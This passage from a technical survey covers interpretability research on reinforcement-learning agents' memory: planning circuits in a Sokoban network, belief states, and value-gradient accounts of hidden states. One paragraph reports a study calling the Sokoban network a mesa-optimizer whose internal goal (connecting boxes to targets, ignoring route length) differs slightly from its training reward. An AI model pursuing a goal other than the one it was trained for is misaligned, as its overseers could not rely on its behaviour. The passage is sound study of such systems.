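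Bush and colleagues also tested a rival idea, that the network stores an ordered list of its next actions. Probes with 10,240 weights, which read a whole layer, predicted the action one to ten steps ahead only modestly better than control probes. The plan evidently represents where things will happen rather than when. A linear probe can't easily turn it into a list, because it is often unclear which of several planned routes the agent will follow first. This may partly explain why DRC's activations helped Chung and colleagues so little in predicting its next five actions.

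### Watching the plan change

Applying the one-square probe to every position gives a map of arrows across the board. The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, although some are wrong or missing, especially those for the agent's own walks between pushes. Over successive ticks, several routes grow in parallel, forward from boxes and backward from targets, until they meet.

The network also drops some routes from its plan. In one hand-made level, the first decoded plan was to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This would have blocked the agent's way to another box, and a few ticks later the plan contained a longer route that left the corridor free. In other levels, the planned routes for two boxes at first led to the same target, and then one switched to a different target. When the researchers added a wall mid-episode, the plan changed to go around it,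 but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed only sometimes.

These are selected examples, and they are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. A more systematic experiment used levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor, and another target in the entrance with a box right beside it. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target brings an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable. If the network works backward from the far end, it should need more time to detect the problem when the corridor is longer. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to five steps before it could move. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps with a corridor of length 2, one with length 6, two with length 10 and three with length 14. It is not obvious why a fixed rule for recognising bad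 first pushes would need more steps for longer corridors.

### Editing the plan

To find out whether the agent follows the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues wrote a different one into its memory. The probe for a label $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$, and adding this vector at a position,

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

makes the memory $g$ there look more like that of a square with label $k$. They built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long way, and 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it chooses the short one. The edit added the "never" vector along the short route at every step, and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the whole level by the long route.

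| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's walk, vectors from trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's walk, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, vectors from trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of the same size often worked about a third of the time, though the rate varied widely between sets of vectors. Perhaps any strong enough disturbance along the short route can make the agent less likely to take it. Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success considerably for the agent's walks and less for the boxes, which means much of the control over walks comes from blocking squares rather than suggesting a direction. Probes for box pushes were most accurate in layer 2, but edits to box routes worked best in layer 3, so a probe's accuracy is not a reliable guide to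 where an edit will have the most effect.

All these edits make the agent play worse than it could. Bush and colleagues therefore tested whether edits could also improve its play, using 200 corridor levels that the agent could solve only if it first stood still. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the nearby box out of the way, let the agent solve many of them without standing still. Damage to the network is very unlikely to improve play, so this test is more convincing than the earlier ones.

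### Reading the plan without a probe

A probe finds a direction that predicts a label, but that direction may include channels that only correlate with the label. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan directly in the channels. They studied a DRC agent of the same size, trained separately for two billion steps, that reads pixels instead of symbols. Each image has one coloured pixel per square of the board, which is 10 by 10 including its border of walls.

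The three layers have 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected each one while the agent played and sorted them by hand:

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation at a square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box from here in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will walk from here in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of two or more such directions |
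| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Objects | 8 | A target, and sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The 59 movement and combined channels are the path channels. Their maps are offset by a square or two from the true board positions, and the researchers corrected for this before reading them.

Some path channels best predict moves within the next ten steps, and others best predict moves ten to fifty steps ahead. This division is useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done, and then the second push moves to a short-term channel. Bush and colleagues' concepts can't express this because they record only the next push on each square.

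The labels are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activation with a linear regression on 17 features, five describing the current board and twelve describing future moves. The predictions correlated with the true activations at 66.4% for box-movement channels and 48.0% for combined ones, but still at 40.2% for channels without a label. The regression probably underestimates how well the labels fit, because the network also stores routes that it later rejects.

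To test which channels matter for long plans, the researchers set a channel's stored value from the previous step to zero and recomputed it from the previous observation alone. The channel could still contribute to short-term computation but could no longer carry a plan over many steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

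They then edited channels on 10,000 recorded steps to make the agent take a chosen action instead of its own. For comparison, the table includes edits along the directions of earlier probes.

| What the researchers edited | Edits that produced the chosen action |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels (two groups of four) | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
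| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels' scores are unsurprising because these channels lie just before the output. Agent-movement channels score lower partly because the test included situations where the agent was pushing a box, when these channels don't matter. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had found a "predictive, not causal" representation. The gap between the channels' and probes' scores is large enough to support this for the agent's movements. For boxes, the gap is less than four percentage points and each score has a margin of error of more than two, so the earlier probes were evidently close to the right directions.

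The two studies also read slightly different parts of the memory. An LSTM layer keeps an internal cell state and an output computed from it. Bush and colleagues used the cell state, and Taufeeque and colleagues used the output. The cell state and output look much alike in this agent, but the agent depends mostly on the output to carry information between moves. Replacing the carried-over cell state with its average reduced performance by 21%, while doing the same to the output left the agent unable to solve any level.

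### One path on a small board

Each channel stands for a direction and each position for a square, which makes the weights between channels interpretable. For example, the network has learned a kernel that takes the "push right" channel at one square and adds it to the same channel one square further right. Pushing a box right moves it to that next square, so the kernel extends a route forward by one push. A mirror-image kernel extends a route backward, and weaker kernels let a route turn a corner.

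A made-up example shows how these parts work together. The board below is part of a larger level with open floor above and to the left, so the agent can get behind the box.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Box | Floor |
| Row 2 | Floor | Wall |
| Row 3 | Floor | Target |

One route pushes the box down, down and right. The other would push it right, down and down, but the wall blocks it. Let $v_k$ be the activation for push number $k$ on a route. In each pass, every activation changes according to

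$$v_k \leftarrow v_k + \tfrac12 v_{k-1} + \tfrac12 v_{k+1} - \tfrac12 r_k$$

The term $v_{k-1}$ extends the route forward from the box, and $v_{k+1}$ extends it backward from the target. The term $r_k$ is the activation of a rival direction on the same square. Here, only the box's square has a rival direction. Missing terms count as zero, and values stay between −1 and 1.

In the real network, kernels that read the observation set the starting values by activating path channels next to boxes and targets and making them negative at walls. In this example, both directions at the box start at 1, and so does the push right from row 3, which would put a box on the target. The "push down" activation on the wall is fixed at −1.

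| Push | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down from the box's square | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Down from row 2, column 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right from row 3, column 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right from the box's square | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Down from row 1, column 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.625 |

In the first pass, the route down the left side links up, because its middle square receives 0.5 from the box's side and 0.5 from the target's side. On the blocked route, 0.5 from the box meets −0.5 from the wall. "Down" and "right" are still tied at the box. In the second pass, the completed route strengthens "down" at the box, while the negative value begins to spread back from the wall. By the third pass, "down" is at its maximum and "right" is negative, which rules out the blocked route.

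The kernel that extends a route backward from a target therefore also passes back the information that a wall blocks the route. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking. If neither route had a wall, the two routes in the example would stay tied forever. The real network avoids this because its weights are not symmetrical. For example, "down" reinforces itself more strongly than "right".

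The real network is more complicated than this example. Its kernels act through the LSTM's gates, and each direction has several channels in different layers, which lets a route grow by several squares per move. Additional negative values at targets stop routes from running past them. To turn the finished route into an action, the network copies box pushes to the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. It extends these movements to the agent's current position, and the next-action channels then pick out the move on that square.

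### Testing the account

In a level with two equally good routes, one direction soon suppressed the other, as expected. When the researchers deleted the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This shows that the competition occurs through those kernels, as the weights suggest.

To study backtracking, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level on a 20 × 20 board in which the route backward from the target first runs into a dead end. Normally, the negative value at the wall spreads back to the last junction, and the network finds the other route. When they forced the value at the wall to be positive, the plan went straight through the wall. They repeated the test on steps from 512 levels where a planned push had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9%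 for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to competition between directions, which also produces negative values in short-term channels. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not separate the two kinds of case to check it.

Another experiment examined why the agent prefers short routes. The researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes in its memory, one of 13 pushes and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. The path channels therefore don't seem to record a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it is usually complete first.

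This account also helped the researchers fix a failure on large boards. They saw in the path channels that on boards much larger than 10 × 10, activations fade as a route grows, so the two ends may never meet. The agent could solve the dead-end level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. Its final layers only fit the original board, so a small probe from the 2024 study chose the actions instead. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 enabled the agent to solve the level at 40 × 40. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 as the factor that worked and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.) On a zigzag level, the same factor raised the largest solvable board from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. Few interpretability results on agents have passed such a practical test, although the kernels are so finely balanced that only a narrow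 range of factors works.

Most of the analysis concerns one trained network. To check whether others are similar, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically, by how well each channel predicted future moves. Each network had between 28 and 36 box- and agent-movement channels, including both short- and long-term ones, with similar extension kernels and similar competition between directions. The automatic labels are only a rough substitute for inspection. On the original network, their F1 score against the hand-made labels for movement channels was 73.7%.

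The account doesn't explain what the 21 unlabeled channels do. Taufeeque and colleagues believe these channels aren't very useful, and this is partly supported by the small effect of deleting the memory of all 37 channels outside the paths. But that test left each channel's short-term computation intact, so some may still do something important within a single move. The account also doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes alters the chosen plan.

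### Whether this is planning

The network fairly clearly meets two of Bush and colleagues' conditions. Its hidden state contains routes before the agent takes them, and altering those routes changes what the agent does over a whole level. It is harder to tell whether the network evaluates plans by predicting their consequences.

The extension kernels encode which square a pushed box will land on, and negative values at walls mark pushes that can't happen. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a transition model, a rule for how actions change the world. A route that fails this check loses strength, and another takes its place. This is a weaker kind of evaluation than MuZero's, because it tests whether a route is possible, whereas MuZero estimates how much reward each line of play will bring. The experiment with the two partly drawn routes suggests that this network doesn't compare routes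 by reward, since it took the longer one even though each extra step reduces the reward.

The network extends routes from both ends, rejects dead ends and tries alternatives. Computer scientists would normally call such a procedure a search, and whether it runs on activations spreading through a maze or on a list of positions seems unimportant. The case for planning is stronger here than the case for look-ahead in chess networks, where the experiments couldn't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. In Sokoban, researchers can watch the route grow and know which weights extend it, and longer problems take longer. In one set of tests, Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, and the network still connected boxes to targets.

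Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, an AI safety term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal of its training. The training reward penalises long routes but the path channels ignore length, which they argue is a visible but harmless difference between the two goals. The evidence for an internal search is good. Calling the activations a value function with its own goal is more of an interpretation, since the only goal anyone has demonstrated is connecting boxes to targets.

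### The role of the board-shaped memory

Much of this work would have been far harder with an ordinary hidden state. The network's hidden state is a grid that matches the board, so one probe with 160 weights could work for all 64 squares. A plain vector of the same size, with 2,048 entries, has no positions that correspond to squares, so each square would need its own probe with 10,240 weights, or 655,360 in total. A researcher who wanted to block one square would first have to find out how the vector encodes it. Extension kernels would be even harder to recognise, because "one square to the right" has no fixed meaning in the weights of an ordinary recurrent network.

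Bush and colleagues applied their method to several other agents, but none of them tests this point. A DRC agent with nine layers and only one tick per move, which is closer to an ordinary recurrent network, represents box routes clearly in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's own route in layers 8 and 9. Another DRC agent, with one layer and nine ticks, gave similar results. They also tried a network of 24 convolutional blocks with no memory. It appears to refine a plan from block to block within a single move, so a plan doesn't require recurrence. But this network never shrinks the image, so each layer keeps the layout of the board.

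Bush and colleagues also studied a small version of Pac-Man, which is also grid-based. In the slides for their study, they describe early evidence of a different kind of planning there, which only looks forward and has a variable horizon. Sokoban suits a search from both ends unusually well because boxes and targets are obvious places to start, and it makes sense that the same architecture would learn something else in a game without a fixed goal.

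Bush and colleagues think their three steps could apply to any model-free agent, but they acknowledge that without a spatial layout, a researcher would have to probe a whole layer and might need non-linear probes. Such probes could compute part of the plan themselves, so the comparison with the raw observation would matter much more than it did here. Agents with unstructured memory can also hold maps of their surroundings, but researchers have to work out how the maps are encoded before they can read them.

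## What a memory should contain: beliefs and value gradients

The Sokoban agent could see the whole board, so its memory held unfinished computation rather than hidden facts. When an agent can't see part of the world, researchers who want to interpret its memory need some idea of what that memory should contain. The classic answer from control theory is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. According to a rival account from 2026, the memory needs only the part of this distribution that affects which action the agent chooses.

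### The belief state

The standard model of such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, which the agent does not see. The agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent then receives a reward and an observation $o'$, which has probability $O(o' \mid s')$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

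The belief state $b$ is the probability distribution over states, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. After each step it changes as follows:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s), \qquad b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s')\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'')\,\bar b(s'')}$$

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) calls these two steps prediction and correction. The prediction accounts for how the world may have changed since the last observation. The correction uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to states that make the new observation likely.

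If two histories lead to the same belief, any plan has the same expected reward after both, because future states and rewards depend only on the current state and later actions. The agent therefore loses nothing by forgetting which history occurred. This means we can treat the belief as the state of a new problem in which nothing is hidden and each action earns the expected reward $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. An optimal policy for this problem is also optimal for the original one, as *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) notes.

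This argument shows that the belief is enough, but not that an agent must have it. Computing the belief requires $T$ and $O$, which a reinforcement-learning agent normally doesn't receive, and becomes impractical when there are very many states. To test whether trained networks encode the belief, researchers therefore use small environments, where they can compute or approximate it and compare it with the network's activations.

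### The belief in the corridor task

In the corridor task from the start of the report, two arrows each point to the rewarded side with probability 0.8. Let $p$ be the belief that this side is the left. The side never changes during an episode, so the prediction step leaves $p$ as it is. After a left arrow, the correction gives

$$p' = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}$$

Starting from 0.5, one left arrow raises the belief to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.64/0.68 = 0.941. If the second arrow points right instead, the belief returns to 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. The blank wall is equally likely whichever side has the reward, so the belief stays the same until the junction. There, the expected reward is $p$ for turning left and $1-p$ for turning right.

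Let $n$ be the number of left arrows minus the number of right arrows.

| Arrows so far | $n$ | Belief in "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Two right | −2 | 0.059 |
| One right | −1 | 0.2 |
| None, or one of each | 0 | 0.5 |
| One left | 1 | 0.8 |
| Two left | 2 | 0.941 |

Each arrow multiplies or divides the odds by 4, so $p/(1-p) = 4^n$, where $n$ starts at 0, increases by 1 for each left arrow and decreases by 1 for each right arrow. A memory can therefore store $n$ instead of the probability. Since $n$ has only five possible values, a small finite machine could also do this.

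A linear probe on such a memory could read the log odds perfectly, because they equal $n \ln 4$, but it could only approximate the probability. The best linear fit to the values after the first and second arrows gives 0.742 instead of 0.8 for one left arrow, and 0.984 instead of 0.941 for two. These errors are small, but they would grow in a task with more arrows, and someone might wrongly conclude from them that the memory held only a rough version of the belief.

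An optimal policy needs even less than the count. An agent that remembers only the first arrow and turns that way earns an average reward of 0.8, and using both arrows earns no more. The arrows agree with probability 0.68, and following them is then right 94.1% of the time. When they disagree, either turn is right half the time, so the average over both cases is still 0.8. A value function needs both arrows, because the expected reward at the junction is 0.941 if they agree and 0.5 if they don't. So what a memory contains may depend on whether training requires accurate values or only good actions.

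### Beliefs in agents trained on reward

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested networks that learn Q-values. One environment was a T-shaped maze, much like the corridor task except that the first observation shows the correct turn with certainty. Another was a mountain where the agent receives only a noisy reading of its altitude. For the mountain, they approximated the belief with a large sample of possible states.

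They measured the mutual information between the hidden state $h$ and the belief $b$,

$$I(h;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable provides about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. It captures any kind of dependence, so a memory scores no lower for storing a count instead of a probability. The exact value is hard to compute, so Lambrechts and colleagues trained another network to estimate a lower bound.

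Mutual information and reward both rose during training. Their correlation was 0.82 in a maze with a corridor of length 50, and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other four settings without added variables. In the shorter maze, no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information earned the maximum reward, and the best networks reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits.

These totals are less informative about memory of the cue than they seem to be, because a network could pass the 5-bit mark by tracking its position alone. The shorter maze has 102 states that do not end the episode, 51 positions for each of two layouts. If all are equally likely, the position accounts for $\log_2 51 = 5.67$ bits and the layout for only 1. The best networks' rewards are clearer evidence than the threshold that they remember the layout. Tracking position also helps them, because later rewards count for less and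 the Q-values thus depend on the distance to the junction.

In the corridor task, a memory that stores only the first arrow has 0.68 of a possible 1.58 bits of information about the final belief, yet it allows perfect play. Information and reward therefore don't have to be correlated. The correlation may be stronger in Lambrechts and colleagues' experiments because their networks had to learn values.

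Another of their experiments tested whether networks keep the whole belief. They added variables that drift at random and have no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. As training went on, the hidden state contained more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones, and this continued long after the policy had become optimal. But with four irrelevant variables in the maze, the hidden state still held more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about them.

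High mutual information shows that the belief can be recovered in principle, but recovering it may take a complicated function, and the policy may not use the belief. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared a trained network more closely with a known optimal procedure. In meta-training, every episode presents a new task from the same family. The weights stay fixed within an episode, so anything the agent learns about the current task has to be in its memory.

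One of these tasks is a choice between two slot machines, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. An agent can play optimally by remembering only the number of successes and failures on each machine. The study covered four such tasks and ten in which the network had to predict the next observation. In all of them, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agent.

To compare the memories, Mikulik and colleagues trained a map $\phi$ from one agent's hidden states to the other's. They then checked, on the same input histories, whether $\phi(h)$ was close to the second agent's actual state and whether the second agent, when placed in the state $\phi(h)$, produced the same output as the first. If both hold, the second agent can simulate the first.

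The optimal agent could simulate the trained networks well, but the reverse was not always true, probably because the networks keep details they do not need. Ordinary training does not penalise this. After "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads", the optimal predictor is in the same state, because only the counts matter, but a network may be in two different states. A map from the network to the counts can merge these states, but a map from the counts to the network cannot recover which one the network was in. Similarly, in the corridor task, a network might distinguish "left, right" from "right, left" even though both give $n = 0$.

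In the slot-machine tasks, the map from the network's states often matched the optimal agent's states about equally well before and after training. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large recurrent network with random weights produces a different vector for almost every history. If so, the map may be computing the counts itself, as can happen with flexible probes, so the comparison of outputs is more convincing evidence.

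### Belief geometry in networks trained to predict

Lambrechts and Mikulik used flexible networks to relate memories to beliefs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked instead whether a linear map is enough. Their networks were transformers that learned to predict the next symbol in a sequence, with no actions or rewards. The sequences came from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits a symbol at each change. If $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting symbol $x$ while moving from one state to another, and $b$ is a row vector, the belief after seeing $x$ is

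$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This combines prediction and correction in one formula.

One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The beliefs that sequences can produce form an intricate fractal in this triangle, so reproducing it is a demanding test. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the 64 entries of the transformer's last internal vector to the correct belief, and the regression's output formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every input near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not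 produce the fractal from arbitrary data.

But a network that predicts the next symbol has to compute the probabilities of the three symbols anyway, and in Mess3 these probabilities distinguish between beliefs in much the same way as the beliefs themselves. A second process avoids this problem. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two were equal. Many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same next-symbol probabilities and differ only in what they imply for later symbols. The distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31), so the network evidently represents distinctions that matter only for later symbols.

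Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all layers to read these beliefs, since no single layer was enough. They point out that the success of a linear map is an empirical finding, because a hand-constructed transformer had already solved the same task without representing beliefs linearly. They worked with processes of three to five hidden states and did not test how the network updates its beliefs. Later, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that transformers carry out a partial, parallel version of this update, constrained by their architecture.

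Training on reward does not necessarily produce the same representations as training on prediction. In the corridor task, a network trained only to predict observations can use the first arrow to predict the second, which points the same way with probability 0.68. After the second arrow, the only remaining observations are blank walls and a junction that always looks the same. The network can then forget both arrows without making its predictions worse, but an agent has to remember at least one of them to get the reward. Conversely, a predictor would have to track the drifting variables that Lambrechts and colleagues' agents gradually ignored.

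*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the study of belief geometry to interacting agents. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers specify the process themselves, compute the beliefs exactly and check whether a transformer represents them. They note that work in reinforcement learning led to the same concept through the belief version of a POMDP. Both approaches identify the same information as sufficient, but whether training on reward makes that information linearly readable is a separate empirical question.

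### Value gradients instead of beliefs

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose a different account for continuous control, such as applying forces to a robot. They describe tasks in terms of costs, which the agent should keep low, rather than rewards. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest possible future cost from state $x$. Its gradient $\lambda = \nabla V(x)$, called the co-state in control theory, gives the rate at which this cost changes as each entry of $x$ increases.

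An action $u$ influences the future by changing the state. If the state changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$, the action changes the future cost at the rate $\lambda^\top g(x)u$. The action may also have a cost of its own, such as $\tfrac12 u^\top R u$ for the energy it uses. Minimising the sum of the two gives

$$u = -R^{-1} g(x)^\top \lambda$$

If $g$ is known or constant, a memory that holds $\lambda$ thus contains what the agent needs from the rest of the problem to choose its action. Leeftink and colleagues argue that the hidden state of a recurrent policy plays the role of $\lambda$.

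The two accounts are easiest to compare when the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. The belief is then a Gaussian distribution, and once its spread has settled to a constant, only its mean $\hat x$ changes. The value gradient at this estimate is

$$h = P\hat x$$

where the matrix $P$ depends on the dynamics and the costs.

For example, suppose a cart should come to rest at position 0. Its state is its position and velocity, and the action is its acceleration. If the cost is half of (position² + 2 × velocity² + acceleration²), solving the standard equation for $P$ gives

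$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the cart is probably 1 metre to the right and moving left at 0.5 metres per second, then $\hat x = (1, -0.5)$ and $h = (1.5, 0)$. The optimal acceleration is minus the second entry of $h$, so the cart should coast for the moment.

A researcher who finds the vector $(1.5, 0)$ in a network can recover the estimate exactly, since $\hat x = P^{-1}h$ whenever $P$ is invertible. The position, for instance, is $(2h_1 - h_2)/3 = 1$. Linear probes for the estimated state and for the value gradient would both score perfectly on this memory, and also on one that stored $\hat x$ itself. Linear probes therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts here, because the estimate and the gradient contain the same information in different coordinates. An intervention would not help either, since changing one also changes the other to match.

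To separate the accounts, Leeftink and colleagues used a nonlinear oscillator. The agent has to bring it to rest but observes only one of its two variables. They computed 500 optimal trajectories numerically and tested how well a linear regression could predict the true value gradients from the hidden states of trained policies. A regression from the true state reached an $R^2$ of 0.870, which is the ceiling for a memory that only tracks the state. They recalculated this ceiling for the states that each policy visited.

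| Network | $R^2$, trained on reward alone | Difference from ceiling | $R^2$, with gradient training | Difference from ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

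After training on reward alone, only S6 was clearly above the ceiling. The other hidden states showed no value-gradient structure beyond what the state already gives, and the LSTM's were well below that level. The last two columns come from networks that were also trained to encode an estimate of the value gradient in their hidden states. With this additional target, all the networks except the LRU were clearly above the ceiling. The target also improved performance on two simulated humanoid robots, but results obtained with it don't show what networks represent without it.

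Even a score above the ceiling is ambiguous. In this task, the true value gradient is a nonlinear function of the state, but the ceiling allows only linear functions. A hidden state with 64 entries may contain several nonlinear functions of the two variables, such as squares or products, and a regression can combine these to predict the gradient better than the raw state does. A fairer test would compare the result with a regression from a general set of nonlinear functions of the state. One of the gradient's two entries is also a multiple of the optimal force when that force is within its limits. The policies computed their actions linearly from the hidden state, so the hidden state of a nearly optimal policy must contain much of this entry, whatever else it represents.

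Leeftink and colleagues call the two accounts "nested rather than opposed". The belief determines which information a memory could use, and the value gradient identifies what the action requires. Lambrechts and colleagues' results on irrelevant variables fit this view, because a variable that never affects the cost has a gradient of zero. The results also fit the simpler idea that a network keeps the relevant part of the belief. The gradient account covers only continuously varying states where $V$ is differentiable, so it doesn't apply directly to the two sides of the corridor.

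### When a linear memory is enough

All the networks in the table except the LSTM and GRU update their hidden state by a linear rule, $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + c_t$, where $A_t$ and $c_t$ may depend on the latest input but not on $h_{t-1}$. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a network can track a belief if the world changes predictably enough, even though Bayes' rule is not linear.

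They work with the logarithm of the belief and leave out the division that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With one entry of $w$ for every state, the exact update is

$$w_t = \log\big(T \exp(w_{t-1})\big) + \ell(o_t)$$

where $\ell(o_t)$ lists the log probability of the current observation in each state. The first term is normally nonlinear because the matrix $T$ mixes the probabilities of different states. If each state leads to exactly one next state, and no two states lead to the same one, then $T$ only rearranges the entries. It can then change places with the exponential, leaving the linear rule

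$$w_t = T w_{t-1} + \ell(o_t)$$

The rewarded side in the corridor never changes, so $T$ leaves both entries unchanged. A left arrow adds $\ln 0.8$ to the entry for "left" and $\ln 0.2$ to the entry for "right", so their difference grows by $\ln 4$. The difference is therefore the count $n$ from before, multiplied by a constant.

The result also holds when the agent's actions influence the state, if each action rearranges the states in this way. Without actions, several states can lead to the same one, but then the memory's input must include several recent observations and the time step. In all these cases, the memory needs one entry for every state.

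A small change to the corridor shows why predictability matters. Suppose the rewarded side switches with probability 0.1 between the two arrows. Then "left, right" gives a belief in "left" of 0.416, and "right, left" gives 0.584. The count is zero for both sequences, so it no longer determines the belief, and a good memory has to give the later arrow more weight.

For worlds that are nearly deterministic, Zhao and colleagues construct a linear memory that does this:

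$$w_t = (1-\delta)\,D w_{t-1} + \delta\,\ell(o_t)$$

The matrix $D$ contains the usual transitions, and the constant $\delta$ sets how quickly old evidence fades. If unusual transitions have a probability of order $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ shrinks suitably with $\varepsilon$, the long-run probability of picking the wrong state as most likely is at most of order $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$. The exact belief does no better. The proof also requires that every observation be possible in every recurring state, and that the observations eventually distinguish these states.

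The guarantee covers which state is most likely, but not its probability. With $\delta = 0.1$, two left arrows in the original corridor would produce a difference of only 0.263 between the entries, which corresponds to a belief of 0.565 instead of 0.941. The agent would still turn the right way, but its value estimate would be far off if it used 0.565 as the probability. The difference would also shrink by 10% with each step along the blank wall, where the observations don't distinguish the two sides and the long-run guarantee doesn't apply.

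Zhao and colleagues tested their memory in a game with 12 positions on a ring, where the agent sees only which of four beacons is strongest and sometimes overshoots or slips. Agents with the hand-built linear memory quickly learned to play well. Agents with the exact belief eventually did best, but only when they received it as probabilities. When they received it as unnormalised logarithms, the values became ever more negative and made training unstable. A standard linear memory learned from scratch needed 256 entries instead of 12 to match a learnable version of the new memory, and it still did worse than the hand-built one.

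The theorems therefore establish what a linear memory can hold, but training may produce something larger or less tidy. They also suggest that the logarithm of the belief, or the difference between two of its entries, is a better target for probes on such networks than the probabilities that earlier studies tried to decode.

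## Reading, shortening and transplanting an agent's memory

In the corridor task, the belief is a single probability, so researchers know exactly what to look for in the memory. For an agent in an unfamiliar house, the belief would be a probability distribution over every floor plan the house might have, which nobody can compute. Researchers therefore have to start from the memory itself, and the simplest approach is to plot it.

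*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents an interactive tool for inspecting an agent's memory. The main example is an agent in ViZDoom, a research version of the 3D game Doom. The agent sees only what is in front of it and has to collect four items in a fixed order. Picking one up too early ends the episode. Its memory is a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 128 entries between −1 and 1. The tool shows the agent's path and actions alongside a heat map of the memory, with one row per entry and one column per time step. Users can filter the heat map by events such as an item coming into view.

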